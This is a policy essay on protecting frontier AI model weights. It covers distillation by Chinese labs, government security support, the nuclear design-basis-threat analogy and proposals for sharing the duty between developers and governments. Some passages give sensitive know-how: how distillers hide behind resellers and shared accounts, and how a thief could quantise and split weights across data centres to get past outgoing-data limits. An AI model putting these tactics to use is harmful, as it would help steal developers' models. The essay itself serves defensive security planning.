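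The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers called "transfer stations", which conceal where a request comes from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

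The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they presented no direct evidence that it had directed them. The agencies also listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may simply have got the end date wrong, an awkward mistake in a public accusation.

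In February, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that they had been targets of distillation, and Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In an April memo, the White House promised to share information with developers. The September advisory added an official accusation and a detailed list of which company had copied which models. These additions are useful to customers, allies and Congress, who otherwise had to rely mostly on what the developers said about their competitors.

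The agencies recommended three immediate actions, all of them for the developers to carry out:

- Detect suspicious use, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage or a subscription that handles far more requests than one customer would need.
- Subtly change the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training.
- Share information about suspicious activity with other developers, cloud companies and resellers.

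Secretly changing answers makes it harder for distillers to notice and switch accounts, but a developer could mistake a busy legitimate customer for a distiller and give that customer worse answers. Competitors that share information may fear breaking antitrust law, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies named neither an organiser nor the legal protections that companies would need. According to Just Security, narrow sharing would probably survive a court challenge, but cautious company lawyers will limit it without official guidance. The government gave such guidance for ordinary cybersecurity information in 2014, and Congress put it into law the next year. The advisory left out legal protection, the one part of the job that developers could not do themselves.

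Developers have had some success in making distillation harder. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which made it harder to extract a model's reasoning, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). One anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that by late November Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. The government's chip rule could also delay new models. According to the same article, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

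### Copying answers and stealing weights

Distillers send their questions through the developer's own service, so the developer can count the questions, slow them down or close the account. The distillers get only answers, and they still need their own chips and engineers to train a model on them. The resulting model only approximates the original. Someone who steals the weights has the original, possibly before the developer has released it, and can run it without using the developer's service.

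Developers also have more time to respond to distillation than to weight theft. Distillation takes many requests over weeks or months, so a developer that notices it late can still withhold the remaining answers. Once somebody has copied the weights, blocking that person's account does not stop them from using the model. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, argued that companies relying on distillation were building on "fragile foundations" because developers would get better at stopping it (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). That argument does not apply to stolen weights, which keep working however much the developer's defences improve.

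The law also treats weight theft and distillation differently. Breaking into a network to copy files is a crime, whereas the September advisory's main complaint is that distillers violated the developers' terms of use. Distillation is a normal research technique, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers face lawsuits from people who say the companies trained on their work illegally.

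The advisory is a poor test of how well the government would help developers prevent weight theft. The distillers were companies that bought access, and developers could do much to stop them without special powers. Against a foreign intelligence service, developers would have a greater need for secret warnings about particular hackers or employees. The government may already have given such warnings, and the public would probably not know.

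### Help announced and help delivered

One principle of the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was that the country's AI systems, and the energy and telecommunications equipment supporting them, should contain no technology from foreign adversaries. Feith reports some progress on this, including action by the Federal Communications Commission against foreign-made power inverters, which someone could use to cut off a data centre's electricity. The plan also told the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the government's standards bodies to refine their rules for trustworthy AI, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025).

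In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to assess the AI models it uses and banned it, with some exceptions, from using DeepSeek's systems (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). These provisions mainly protect the government as a customer. The security standards that the Pentagon must write for its suppliers could protect model weights more directly.

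The most relevant promise is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, staging mock attacks, helping to vet staff, protecting data centres, and doing security research that companies cannot do alone. These would give developers many of the things in the table that they lack. But the memorandum does not require the partnerships to include any of them, and no company has to take part.

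The NSA was to contribute through its AI Security Center, which it now calls the *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The centre's stated purpose is to promote secure AI in classified government systems and the defence industry. It also offers to work with other companies, and the memorandum expressly extends its role to frontier developers. In August, Kosiba, an NSA official, told Defense One (2026) that there were "a lot of conversations" with these developers, but would not name them or say whether any had given the NSA access to an unreleased model. Those talks may have been as much about the NSA's own use of AI as about protecting the weights. The deadline for the partnerships passed in early October, and any partnership formed by then could well be secret.

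Two bills would involve the government more directly in the security of model weights. A House bill, as summarised by Congress Docket, would create an "AI security playbook" on protecting weights, controlling access and countering insiders and spies, with a public part for companies and possibly a classified annex. A Senate bill, published by the U.S. Congress, would classify the theft of weights from a developer that supplies the Pentagon as a "covered incident". Neither bill would help much if the agencies lacked the staff to act on what they learned.

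CISA in particular is short of staff. By June 2026 it had lost about a third of its workforce in a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Horizon's fellowship places AI experts in government, so Horizon has an interest in drawing attention to shortages, but a loss that large is still a problem. The NSA has far more technical expertise, though it also has to gather foreign intelligence, and the memorandum gave it several other AI tasks with the same deadline.

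Britain's best-documented help is less specific to AI developers. The NCSC's warning about hijacked routers applies to any company that Chinese hackers might attack. The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks show developers what they may soon have to withstand, but do not test a developer's own defences.

### How well do governments keep their own secrets?

Governments' record of protecting their own secrets gives some reason to doubt that they are better at it than AI developers. American officials have concluded several times that China stole sensitive national security information, notably about military aircraft. The FBI and NSA's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (August 2026) warned of a further campaign. Officials also suspect hackers tied to China of breaching sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, the two agencies a developer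 might most want to ask for help.

Vetting has failed too. The American Bazaar reports that Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer recruited by Chinese spies, was sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2019. Soviet spies also got into the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, although the army ran it and had its main laboratory in the New Mexico desert.

This evidence makes governments look worse than they are. Spies try harder to steal state secrets than most company secrets, and thefts that a government prevents rarely become public. Nobody has compared how often states and AI developers lose secrets to equally capable attackers. But the failures are serious enough that developers should not assume that moving the most advanced models into state-run facilities, as some have proposed, would by itself make the weights safer.

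The case for state help is stronger outside the developer's own network. A developer knows its own computers better than the NSA does, but it cannot intercept a foreign service's messages or search a suspect's home. OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring people from American intelligence agencies who know how spies work. Those people lose their official powers when they leave government, and the agencies have fewer experts left to help other companies.

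## Does the nuclear division of duty fit the theft of model weights?

The nuclear division of duty is a suitable way to decide who must protect model weights from which attackers, but it works badly as a plan for stopping a theft in progress. A thief can copy the weights unnoticed, and police cannot interrupt the copying. If a government took responsibility for the attackers that developers cannot stop, it would have to do most of its work before the theft began.

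### What others have made of the comparison

Several writers have compared AI developers with nuclear operators, mostly to show how much is at stake. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) describes the leading developers as "more like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" than drug companies. He thinks companies will fail if they have to defend themselves against a determined state. He wants government-audited data centres, federal vetting of staff, and rules that treat the most dangerous models as state secrets. That is more than the United States requires of an ordinary nuclear power plant, which private guards protect.

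AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* compares SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale, with the protection of nuclear weapons. But the American government owns its weapons sites and pays to protect them, so the comparison does little to show how a government and a private company should divide the duty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which models AI institutions on nuclear ones, is more relevant. Under its proposal, companies would tell the government how they protect their weights, and in time they might need help from its intelligence and security agencies to withstand an attack by a state.

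RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) made a more cautious comparison in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, which studied nuclear regulation alongside American security rules for chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records and other fields. They found an important similarity in that the public would bear most of the harm from a serious theft, so companies have too little reason to spend enough on preventing one. But they also found little precedent for a security failure at an AI company doing serious harm to society. They warn against treating the older rules as best practices to copy.

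The lack of precedent would make a design basis threat (DBT) for weights harder to write. Nuclear officials start by listing the targets where an attack could release an unacceptable amount of radiation. AI officials would first have to agree on how much harm the theft of a particular model would cause.

Detailed comparisons may be rare because the two fields have had little contact. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes two online meetings that brought the two fields together in 2025, but they were about how criminals might use AI against nuclear sites.

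| Feature | Nuclear site | Model weights | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined duty | Operator must defeat the attackers in the DBT | Developer could have to defeat a described team of hackers | Yes |
| Threshold | State is mainly responsible for stronger attackers | No agency has this job | Yes, as something to copy |
| Basis of the threshold | What attackers can do | Defenders often cannot tell who the attackers are | Yes |
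| Expected attacker | Terrorists or criminals | Foreign states | No |
| Noticing a theft | Material is missing | The original is still there | No |
| Recovery | Police may find the material | Nobody can show that every copy is gone | No |
| Location | Usually one site under one government | Copies in several data centres, sometimes abroad | Only partly |
| Response during the attack | Guards, then police or soldiers | Developer's own security staff | Only for a physical break-in |

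### A duty that someone can test

A DBT describes a particular opponent for the operator to prepare for, and the IAEA regards it as a clear basis for defining the operator's responsibilities. A regulator could likewise require an AI developer to protect its weights against, for example, ten skilled hackers with six months, two software flaws that nobody else knows about, and the help of one bribed technician. Testers could then play the part of that team to see whether the developer passes, which they couldn't do if the developer had only promised to keep out "sophisticated" attackers.

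Mitch and colleagues give a good reason to have outsiders run the test. The Pentagon used to let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place. Some lacked even multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password. The Pentagon then began to require independent assessments for many contracts.

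A hacking test would go out of date faster than a mock attack on a reactor. The threat from ten people with rifles changes little from one year to the next, but the hacking ability of AI models rose sharply between April and December 2026. The IAEA suggests reviewing a design basis threat every 12 to 18 months, which would be too infrequent for model weights.

The threshold is useful instead because it forces a government to decide who deals with attackers above it. In the United States, nobody has that job for AI data centres. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), the industry lacks the critical infrastructure designation that triggers federal coordination and security standards, so no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to data centres and working with the industry on them. Officials who wrote a DBT for weights would have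 to ask which agency would deal with the attackers they left out. Naming an agency would not ensure that it prepared, as the untested American arrangements for attacks beyond the nuclear DBT show.

### Who is the hacker?

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. According to AI Frontiers, the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government. Companies often can't say more than that even long after an intrusion, and they usually know less while it is happening. If a law made developers responsible for defending against criminals and the state responsible for defending against spies, both could be unsure for months which of them was responsible for dealing with an intruder.

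The American nuclear regulator avoids this problem by defining the operator's duty according to what attackers can do. This approach also works for model weights, though it is more useful for planning defenses than for responding to an attack. A foreign intelligence service may begin with the same phishing email a petty criminal would send and save its rare software flaws for later. Security staff who see the email cannot tell whether the sender's abilities exceed those the company must defend against. They should treat every intruder as their responsibility, just as reactor guards fight anyone who breaks in.

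### Foreign states are the expected attackers

A reactor operator's DBT covers the attackers that officials consider most plausible, such as a small group of terrorists. An invading army is an extreme case for a reactor, but foreign states are the attackers one should expect to target model weights. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* cites FBI officials' warnings that China and other states are targeting American AI companies. Theft by a foreign state is also one of the scenarios in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines how ready the federal government is for AI-related threats.

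States also have the most to gain from stealing model weights. A government is more likely than a criminal gang to have the chips to run a stolen model on a large scale and the organisations to use it for espionage or war. *Certified Safe* (2024) treats theft by a well-resourced actor, such as a foreign state, as the most worrying case.

If a government copied the nuclear threshold, it would take on the main threat itself and test developers mostly against lesser ones. That could still be sensible, since some state operations are more than any company could defend against. But the state could no longer hold its share of the protection in reserve for rare emergencies. RAND thought that each leading cyber power could mount an SL4-class operation every few days, so the responsible agencies would have to work on the problem constantly.

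In the strictest of Mitch and colleagues' four options, the government would set and enforce security standards for developers of high-risk models, including standards for protection against attacks by states. Developers would then be responsible for stopping some of the attackers that a nuclear regulator leaves to the government. The argument for this is that a developer controls the computers the attackers have to get through, and no agency can secure those from outside.

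### One copy is enough

Dividing plutonium among ten stores limits what a thief can take from any one of them. But copying a model to ten data centres gives a thief ten places to steal the whole model, so one badly protected site leaves the weights badly protected, however secure the other nine are. If each data centre has a 2% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

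The nuclear division of duty is harder to apply when a developer runs its model abroad. The nuclear treaty makes each state responsible for protection within its own territory. If an American developer runs its model in a data centre in another country, the FBI cannot search the building or arrest anyone there without that country's consent. The host government has those powers, but it may care less about protecting the model than the US government does, or may want a copy for itself. Nuclear material crosses borders too, but governments can plan and escort each shipment, whereas a model may run abroad all year.

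Lisa Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted the SL5 standard, would keep the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", which are isolated groups of machines, each inside a single building, with far stricter controls than the rest of the network. Researchers could work from other sites without direct access to the weights. This suits a model that a developer uses only for its own research, but it is much less clear how a developer could serve customers around the world this way. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart called it an open question whether developers could keep running their models for customers at all under SL5.

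### How long does it take to steal a terabyte?

The size of a model's weights file delays a thief, as barriers do at a nuclear site. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the number of seconds needed to copy it out is 8 trillion divided by the number of bits that can leave the network each second. The developer can lengthen that time by limiting the speed of outgoing data.

Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, and the developer's security staff notice the theft and cut the connection six hours after the copying starts.

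| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte | Share copied after six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | All of it |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 27% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.7% |
| 0.25 megabits per second | About a year | Less than 0.1% |

A limit on how fast data can leave the network delays a thief until staff can respond, as a steel door does at a reactor. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief finishes almost four hours before anyone acts. If the limit is 10 megabits per second, staff responding just as quickly stop the theft when less than 3% of the file has left.

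It also has the same weakness. If nobody notices anything for ten days, the thief gets the whole model at either speed. Skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years, so nine days is not long. Even after an alarm, somebody needs the authority to disconnect very expensive machines because of a suspicion.

Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on outgoing data that keeps the weights inside even if every other measure fails. A very low limit may work even without detection, because models go out of date. At 0.25 megabits per second, the thief would need about a year to copy the weights, and by then the developer would probably have a better model. Plutonium does not go out of date, so weights may be easier to protect on this one point.

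A thief could beat the times in the table by storing each number less precisely, which would shrink the file before it was sent. If that cut the file to a quarter of its size, 9.3 days would become 2.3. If the thief could also take a different quarter of the smaller file from each of four data centres, each with its own limit of 10 megabits per second, the theft would take about 14 hours. These limits also wouldn't slow down an employee who carried the weights out on a drive.

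Low limits can also restrict how many customers a developer can serve. Ten megabits per second is enough to send 200 characters a second to about 6,000 people at once, which is far too few for a popular chatbot. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answer more briefly and then compressed the result, which reduced the data to about 3% of its original size. A developer that now sends uncompressed text could cut its limit from 10 megabits per second to 0.3 and still answer as many questions. Stealing a terabyte would then take about ten months. Customers would have to accept shorter, reworded answers, and the developer would need more computing power to produce them.

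In all these cases, the developer's own staff have to stop the theft. Even an FBI agent who arrived in time could only ask an engineer to cut the connection. Case Lackner and Kara note that attackers on the highest-risk nuclear sites would probably need physical access to complete the attack, which gives armed responders someone to confront. But a thief who copies weights over a network may never enter the building or even the country.

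By contrast, the nuclear arrangement fits a physical break-in at a data centre almost unchanged. Thiergart and colleagues borrow the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, which require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the secrets are in the open, or within 15 if they are in approved containers. A developer whose nearest police are 40 minutes away would need its own guards, just as a nuclear operator does.

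### Help has to come before the attack

If the state cannot intervene during a theft, it has to do its share of the protection beforehand. Arnold calls arrests after a theft "fundamentally reactive", and they do not bring the weights back. An intelligence warning is useful only if it arrives before the copying finishes. At 1 gigabit per second, copying takes just over two hours, so even an agency that learns of the theft as it begins has only that long to give warning.

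Vetting has to happen even earlier, before an engineer gets access. In a draft, Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of private vetting. Employees would fill in a form modelled on the one the American government uses for security clearances, and those with the most access would also be interviewed. They describe private vetting as inherently limited and leave open whether the government has to take part.

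Changes to chip design take longest, because chips can help to protect a model from someone who has taken over the computer around them only if engineers include the necessary features before manufacturing. Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in current products. Some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the computer's main processor, and chip makers generally do not design against physical attacks. A developer can ask for better chips, and a government can strengthen the request by setting standards or buying the chips itself. The US government has started with buildings. In August 2026 its standards institute, NIST, published a first draft of security recommendations for AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

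Developers could not adopt the government's methods unchanged. In her talk, Thiergart said that American clearances take too long for the AI industry. Compartmentalising information, as secret programmes do, would make research too slow, and few engineers would agree to move to a remote site in the desert. She wants to adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones where necessary, but developers may not have time for this.

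At a nuclear site, the operator delays the strongest attackers until the state's forces arrive. With model weights, the state has to prepare the defences in advance, and the developer then has to face the attackers alone. The developer therefore needs monitoring and a plan for disconnecting its machines, even against attackers who are officially the state's responsibility.

### Nuclear states also act in advance

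The best defence of the analogy is that nuclear states, too, act before the alarm. Under the IAEA's 2021 guide, state agencies write the threat assessment before the operator designs its defences. For a new site, the state may choose to design against stronger attackers than the current assessment calls for, since later upgrades can be expensive. When a threat changes too quickly for a full review, officials should have a way to pass the information to operators. They can also agree on alert levels beforehand, each with extra measures that operators put in place as soon as the state raises the level.

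All of this could work for weights. If an agency learned that foreign hackers were targeting developers, it could raise the alert level without revealing its source. Each developer would then lower its limits on outgoing data and suspend remote access until the warning ended.

Hijacked airliners are the closest nuclear parallel to the theft of model weights by a state's hackers. American regulators left airliner attacks to other agencies, whose passenger screening and other precautions take effect almost entirely before an aircraft comes near a reactor. The nuclear model therefore does not always depend on police reaching the site during an attack. The analogy holds if we compare a state's hackers with an airliner rather than a truck bomb.

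But if an airliner hit a reactor, officials would know at once that the screening had failed, and the IAEA expects such an event to prompt a review of the threat assessment and the DBT. If a foreign service copied a model undetected, the developer might keep passing its tests, the agencies might go on believing that their precautions worked, and nothing would prompt a review.

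## How should developers and governments share the duty?

In a hypothetical case, a foreign intelligence service has spent a year befriending an engineer at an American AI developer. The engineer, who has gambling debts, can start jobs on the machines that hold the weights of the company's best model, but a second employee has to approve any copying. The service can forge that approval using a zero-day flaw in the approval software. It needs both the engineer and the flaw to get the weights. The developer limits how fast data can leave its network, so the one-terabyte file will take about nine days to transfer.

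The developer can see the engineer's jobs and the traffic leaving its network. Only a government has much chance of seeing the foreign officer's meetings with the engineer. But an agency that knew about the flaw might want to keep it secret so its own hackers could use it. There are five main proposals for who should stop a theft like this, and several people support more than one of them.

### Make developers protect themselves

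Developers create the risk and profit from it, so one proposal is that they should make their own weights safe from foreign states. Anne Neuberger came close to this view in December 2026 when she called for stricter legal requirements on developers, though she did not say that they should meet them without help. Advocates of light regulation would also leave security to developers, but without a legal requirement. According to Arnold, who disagrees with them, they argue that companies already have strong incentives to act responsibly.

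If developers have to pay for all their own protection, they will count it as part of the cost of a model and have a reason not to build models they can't afford to protect. Developers also have much of the necessary skill. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) said that most of the best defensive specialists work for technology companies. Ladish used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the misuse of AI.

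But Ladish doubted that companies would go far enough by themselves. He thought their incentives might get them to SL3, or in some cases SL4, but not to SL5, which he guessed would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Nevo explains part of the problem in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. If a foreign state hid a back door in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime, and they might not suffer if the state quietly copied the weights for its own spies.

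A law that bound every American developer would at least stop them from gaining an advantage over one another by spending less on security. Lawsuits could add some pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every AI safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability alone is not enough.

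Liability would do little in the engineer's case. A victim of the foreign service's next cyber attack would have to show that the attackers used an AI model, that it was a copy of this developer's model, and that the developer had been careless with it. Nor can any law give a company the ability to follow the officer who recruited the engineer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that only the government has the powers that SL5 requires, including counterintelligence. It is therefore easier to defend requiring developers to reach SL4 on their own than SL5.

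### Let the government set the test

Under a version of the nuclear arrangement, the government would describe the attackers that developers must be able to stop, test whether developers can stop them, and deal with stronger attackers itself. Mitch and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for the developers' share of the duty. Their strictest option would turn the Commerce Department's AI standards centre into a regulator, which they think may be warranted if policymakers believe that frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe.

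The strictest rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers would write a security plan, inspectors would check it, and government hackers from the NSA or CISA would try to break in. A developer would have to report a significant breach within 72 hours of discovering it. After a critical failure, it might have 30 days to fix the problem. If it missed that deadline, the regulator could fine it. For severe or repeated violations, the regulator could also halt the training of frontier models.

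The best reason to involve the government is that it can run better tests. Ladish thinks governments have the best offensive hackers, and that commercial testers can't legally do some of what foreign spies do, such as placing an agent in a company. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to attack strategically important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. Such an exercise could combine a pretend traitor with a real flaw, as in the invented case.

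Mitch and colleagues are less clear about where the developer's duty would end. Their example standard would require developers to prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from reaching the weights, which seems to set no upper limit, though they write in a footnote that such standards should generally aim for SL3 and SL4. Someone would still have to stop the strongest attackers, and none of the four elements of the plan gives an agency that responsibility. A law that followed the nuclear model would have to assign it.

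It would also have to set out what the agency must provide to developers. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, has called for the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialised expertise, as Mehta (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Both would help developers prepare for attackers below the threshold and just above it.

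Who is responsible for guarding against the engineer depends on where the government sets the threshold. If its description of the attackers included bribed employees and unknown flaws, the developer would be responsible for preventing this theft. If it left out bribed employees, as Anthropic's current policy does when a state has recruited them, the FBI or another agency would have to handle the case.

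Strict rules could slow American developers but not their Chinese competitors, and small companies would find compliance hardest to afford. Mitch and colleagues found that security rules for defence contractors had deterred some small businesses from bidding. To reduce the burden, they propose lighter requirements for less powerful models, and they note that there are few enough frontier developers for a regulator to deal closely with each one.

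Some of the industry supports such rules. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed legal security requirements for weights and the power to block risky models. It also wants outside evaluators to be assigned to companies, so that a company can't pick the most lenient one. Anthropic could presumably comply with all this more easily than a start-up, so the tiers should be sensible, but the best models should still have to meet a standard.

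### Build secure facilities together

Nevo wants the government and industry to build data centres that meet SL5. Officials would first study whether this could be done, then fund small pilot sites that could run models but not do their main training. Full-scale sites would follow and would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

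The SL5 Task Force is working towards the same level of security with about 50 participants, including AI developers, chip suppliers and national security leaders. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, it plans to propose research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA, which funds research for the Pentagon.

This approach would let each side supply what the other lacks. In *Security*, Thiergart said that SL5, unlike the lower levels, would need the industry and the government to work together. She also said the effort would still be worthwhile if China caught up, because rivals will have a stronger reason to sabotage each other's models once AI systems do much of the AI research. A country that loses even a few weeks at that stage might never recover its position. A site that keeps thieves away from the weights should also make it harder to tamper with them.

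Nevo would not require anyone to use the new facilities immediately. The aim is to have the tools ready in case a model becomes strategically important, and Nevo argues that preparing them does not in itself slow AI progress. In an emergency, the pilot sites could house a model that turned out, after training, to need much better protection.

But such a model would already have spent weeks or months in an ordinary data centre, and the foreign service in the invented case needs only nine days. Moving the model would help if nobody had copied it yet, but its owner could not be sure of that. The government could avoid the problem by requiring developers to train certain models at secure sites from the start. That would remove much of the flexibility Nevo wants to keep, and it could not happen until the full-scale sites existed.

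### Move the most dangerous models into state hands

A government could house the most dangerous models itself, or even decide who may run them. Few people want it to take over completely. Ladish thought some form of partial nationalisation might be necessary, perhaps with the government securing the computing facilities, but said he had no clear plan. Arnold would make the most dangerous models state secrets, and would identify them partly by how well they plan and make decisions without human help. He does not think the country necessarily needs something like the Manhattan Project.

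Centralisation would reduce the number of places to attack. If five companies have similar models, a foreign intelligence service can target whichever has the worst security, even if the law requires the same level from all five. Ladish also points out that hiring laws limit how closely companies can screen applicants, and that somebody needs armed guards to stop thieves from taking the hard drives.

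Some of what AI companies know already resembles a state secret. According to Faisal, the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects data worldwide. Government codebreakers would almost certainly have kept such discoveries in a classified building.

The recent suspected breach of networks used by the CIA and the FBI is one reason to doubt that classified buildings always keep secrets safe. In one of two older examples that Ladish gives, Chinese hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter by starting with the less secure companies working on it. A state-run data centre would also depend on outside suppliers.

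Hackers working for China also stole 22 million government personnel records. The US security clearance form asks about debts, relationships and foreign contacts, so a spy with a collection of completed forms could work out whom to blackmail and how. If the government vetted every engineer with access to model weights, it would create another such collection, which would include the hypothetical engineer's gambling debts.

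Ladish answers that the government should supply security while the companies' own engineers keep working on the models. He warns that handing the whole problem to the government would be "a recipe for disaster", partly because it can't pay enough to hire the best engineers. His compromise is similar to Nevo's jointly run facilities, differing mainly in whether the company or the state decides what the model may do.

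### Wait until the weights are safe

A developer that can't protect its next model could put off training it, as Anthropic recently did for a short time. Nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet, and delaying training requires no new agency or secret intelligence.

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described steps the company was taking to slow down. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it then had. It delayed that generation's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, primarily to improve alignment and the protection of the weights. Amodei adds that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

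Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if Anthropic has not made enough progress by January. The passage announcing the delay gives no RAND level or other measure of security, so outsiders will find it hard to tell in January whether Anthropic has met its own standard.

Other developers have also linked their pace to their safeguards. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, that stronger monitoring, alignment and security were guiding how fast it developed models. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. But delaying a release does nothing to prevent theft, because a spy can copy a finished model that hasn't been released.

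The usual objection to waiting is that rivals will not wait. Amodei partly shares this concern and opposes a complete pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. SL5 is unlikely to be possible before 2028, so a company that waited for it could lose its whole lead.

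But a developer can also lose its lead by training a model it cannot protect. If a Chinese intelligence service copied the finished model in nine days, China would have it many months before its own companies could have built an equivalent. Competition with China is therefore a reason for security as well as speed, though how strong a reason depends on how likely the theft is, and nobody outside the intelligence services has a good estimate of that.

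Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects from the other side that Anthropic is doing too little. Lifland's AI forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimates from its model that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues. The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement to slow down. If China refused, it would resume research slowly.

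That forecast predicts when dangerous AI will arrive, not whether Anthropic can protect its next model. Six weeks could be long enough to tighten the limit on outgoing data, for example, but is far too short to reach SL5. The delay has a bigger weakness as a security measure, because it protects only the next model, while Anthropic's present models stay behind defences the company itself has called inadequate.

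A law could make waiting less of a disadvantage for any one company. Amodei favours stopping developers from training or deploying new models until they have matching safeguards, and would have a federal standards centre decide when a pause is necessary. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block training, but would rather limit how much computing power developers use for AI research. Amodei's approach is better for protecting weights, because a developer could obey a computing limit and still guard its models badly.

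### The engineer's case under each proposal

The table shows who would be responsible for stopping the engineer and the foreign service. The second row assumes that the threat set by the government includes bribed insiders and unknown flaws.

| Proposal | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers protect themselves | Developer screens staff and limits copying | Developer watches staff and outgoing data | Developer cuts the connection; police can arrest the engineer later | Developer |
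| Government sets the test | Developer, to a standard that the government tests | Developer; FBI may spot the foreign officer | Developer cuts the connection; FBI pursues the engineer and officer | Developer for its defences, taxpayers for tests and intelligence |
| Joint facilities | Government helps with vetting; both sides secure the site | Joint security team and intelligence agencies | Joint security team, then FBI | Taxpayers and developers |
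| State houses the models | State | State | State | Taxpayers, unless developers pay rent |
| Wait | Developer or regulator delays training | Nobody has to for the untrained model; the developer still must for existing ones | Same as for detection | Developer, through lost sales; customers, who get the model later |

Whoever runs the computers has to cut the connection, so the proposals differ more over prevention and payment than over that step. Every proposal except waiting also requires someone to notice within nine days that a trusted employee is helping a thief.

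A government could also combine these proposals. It could require SL4 now, help build SL5 facilities for later, and bar developers from training certain models until those facilities are ready. Arnold's tiers also combine several proposals, with disclosure and some secrecy for models of intermediate risk and much stricter state control for the most dangerous.

### Would developers take less care?

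People tend to be less careful when somebody else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the government took responsibility for the strongest attackers, a developer might lobby to set the threshold for government responsibility low, and build its defences only to that level. After a theft, the developer would also have a reason to claim that the attackers had been too strong for any company to stop.

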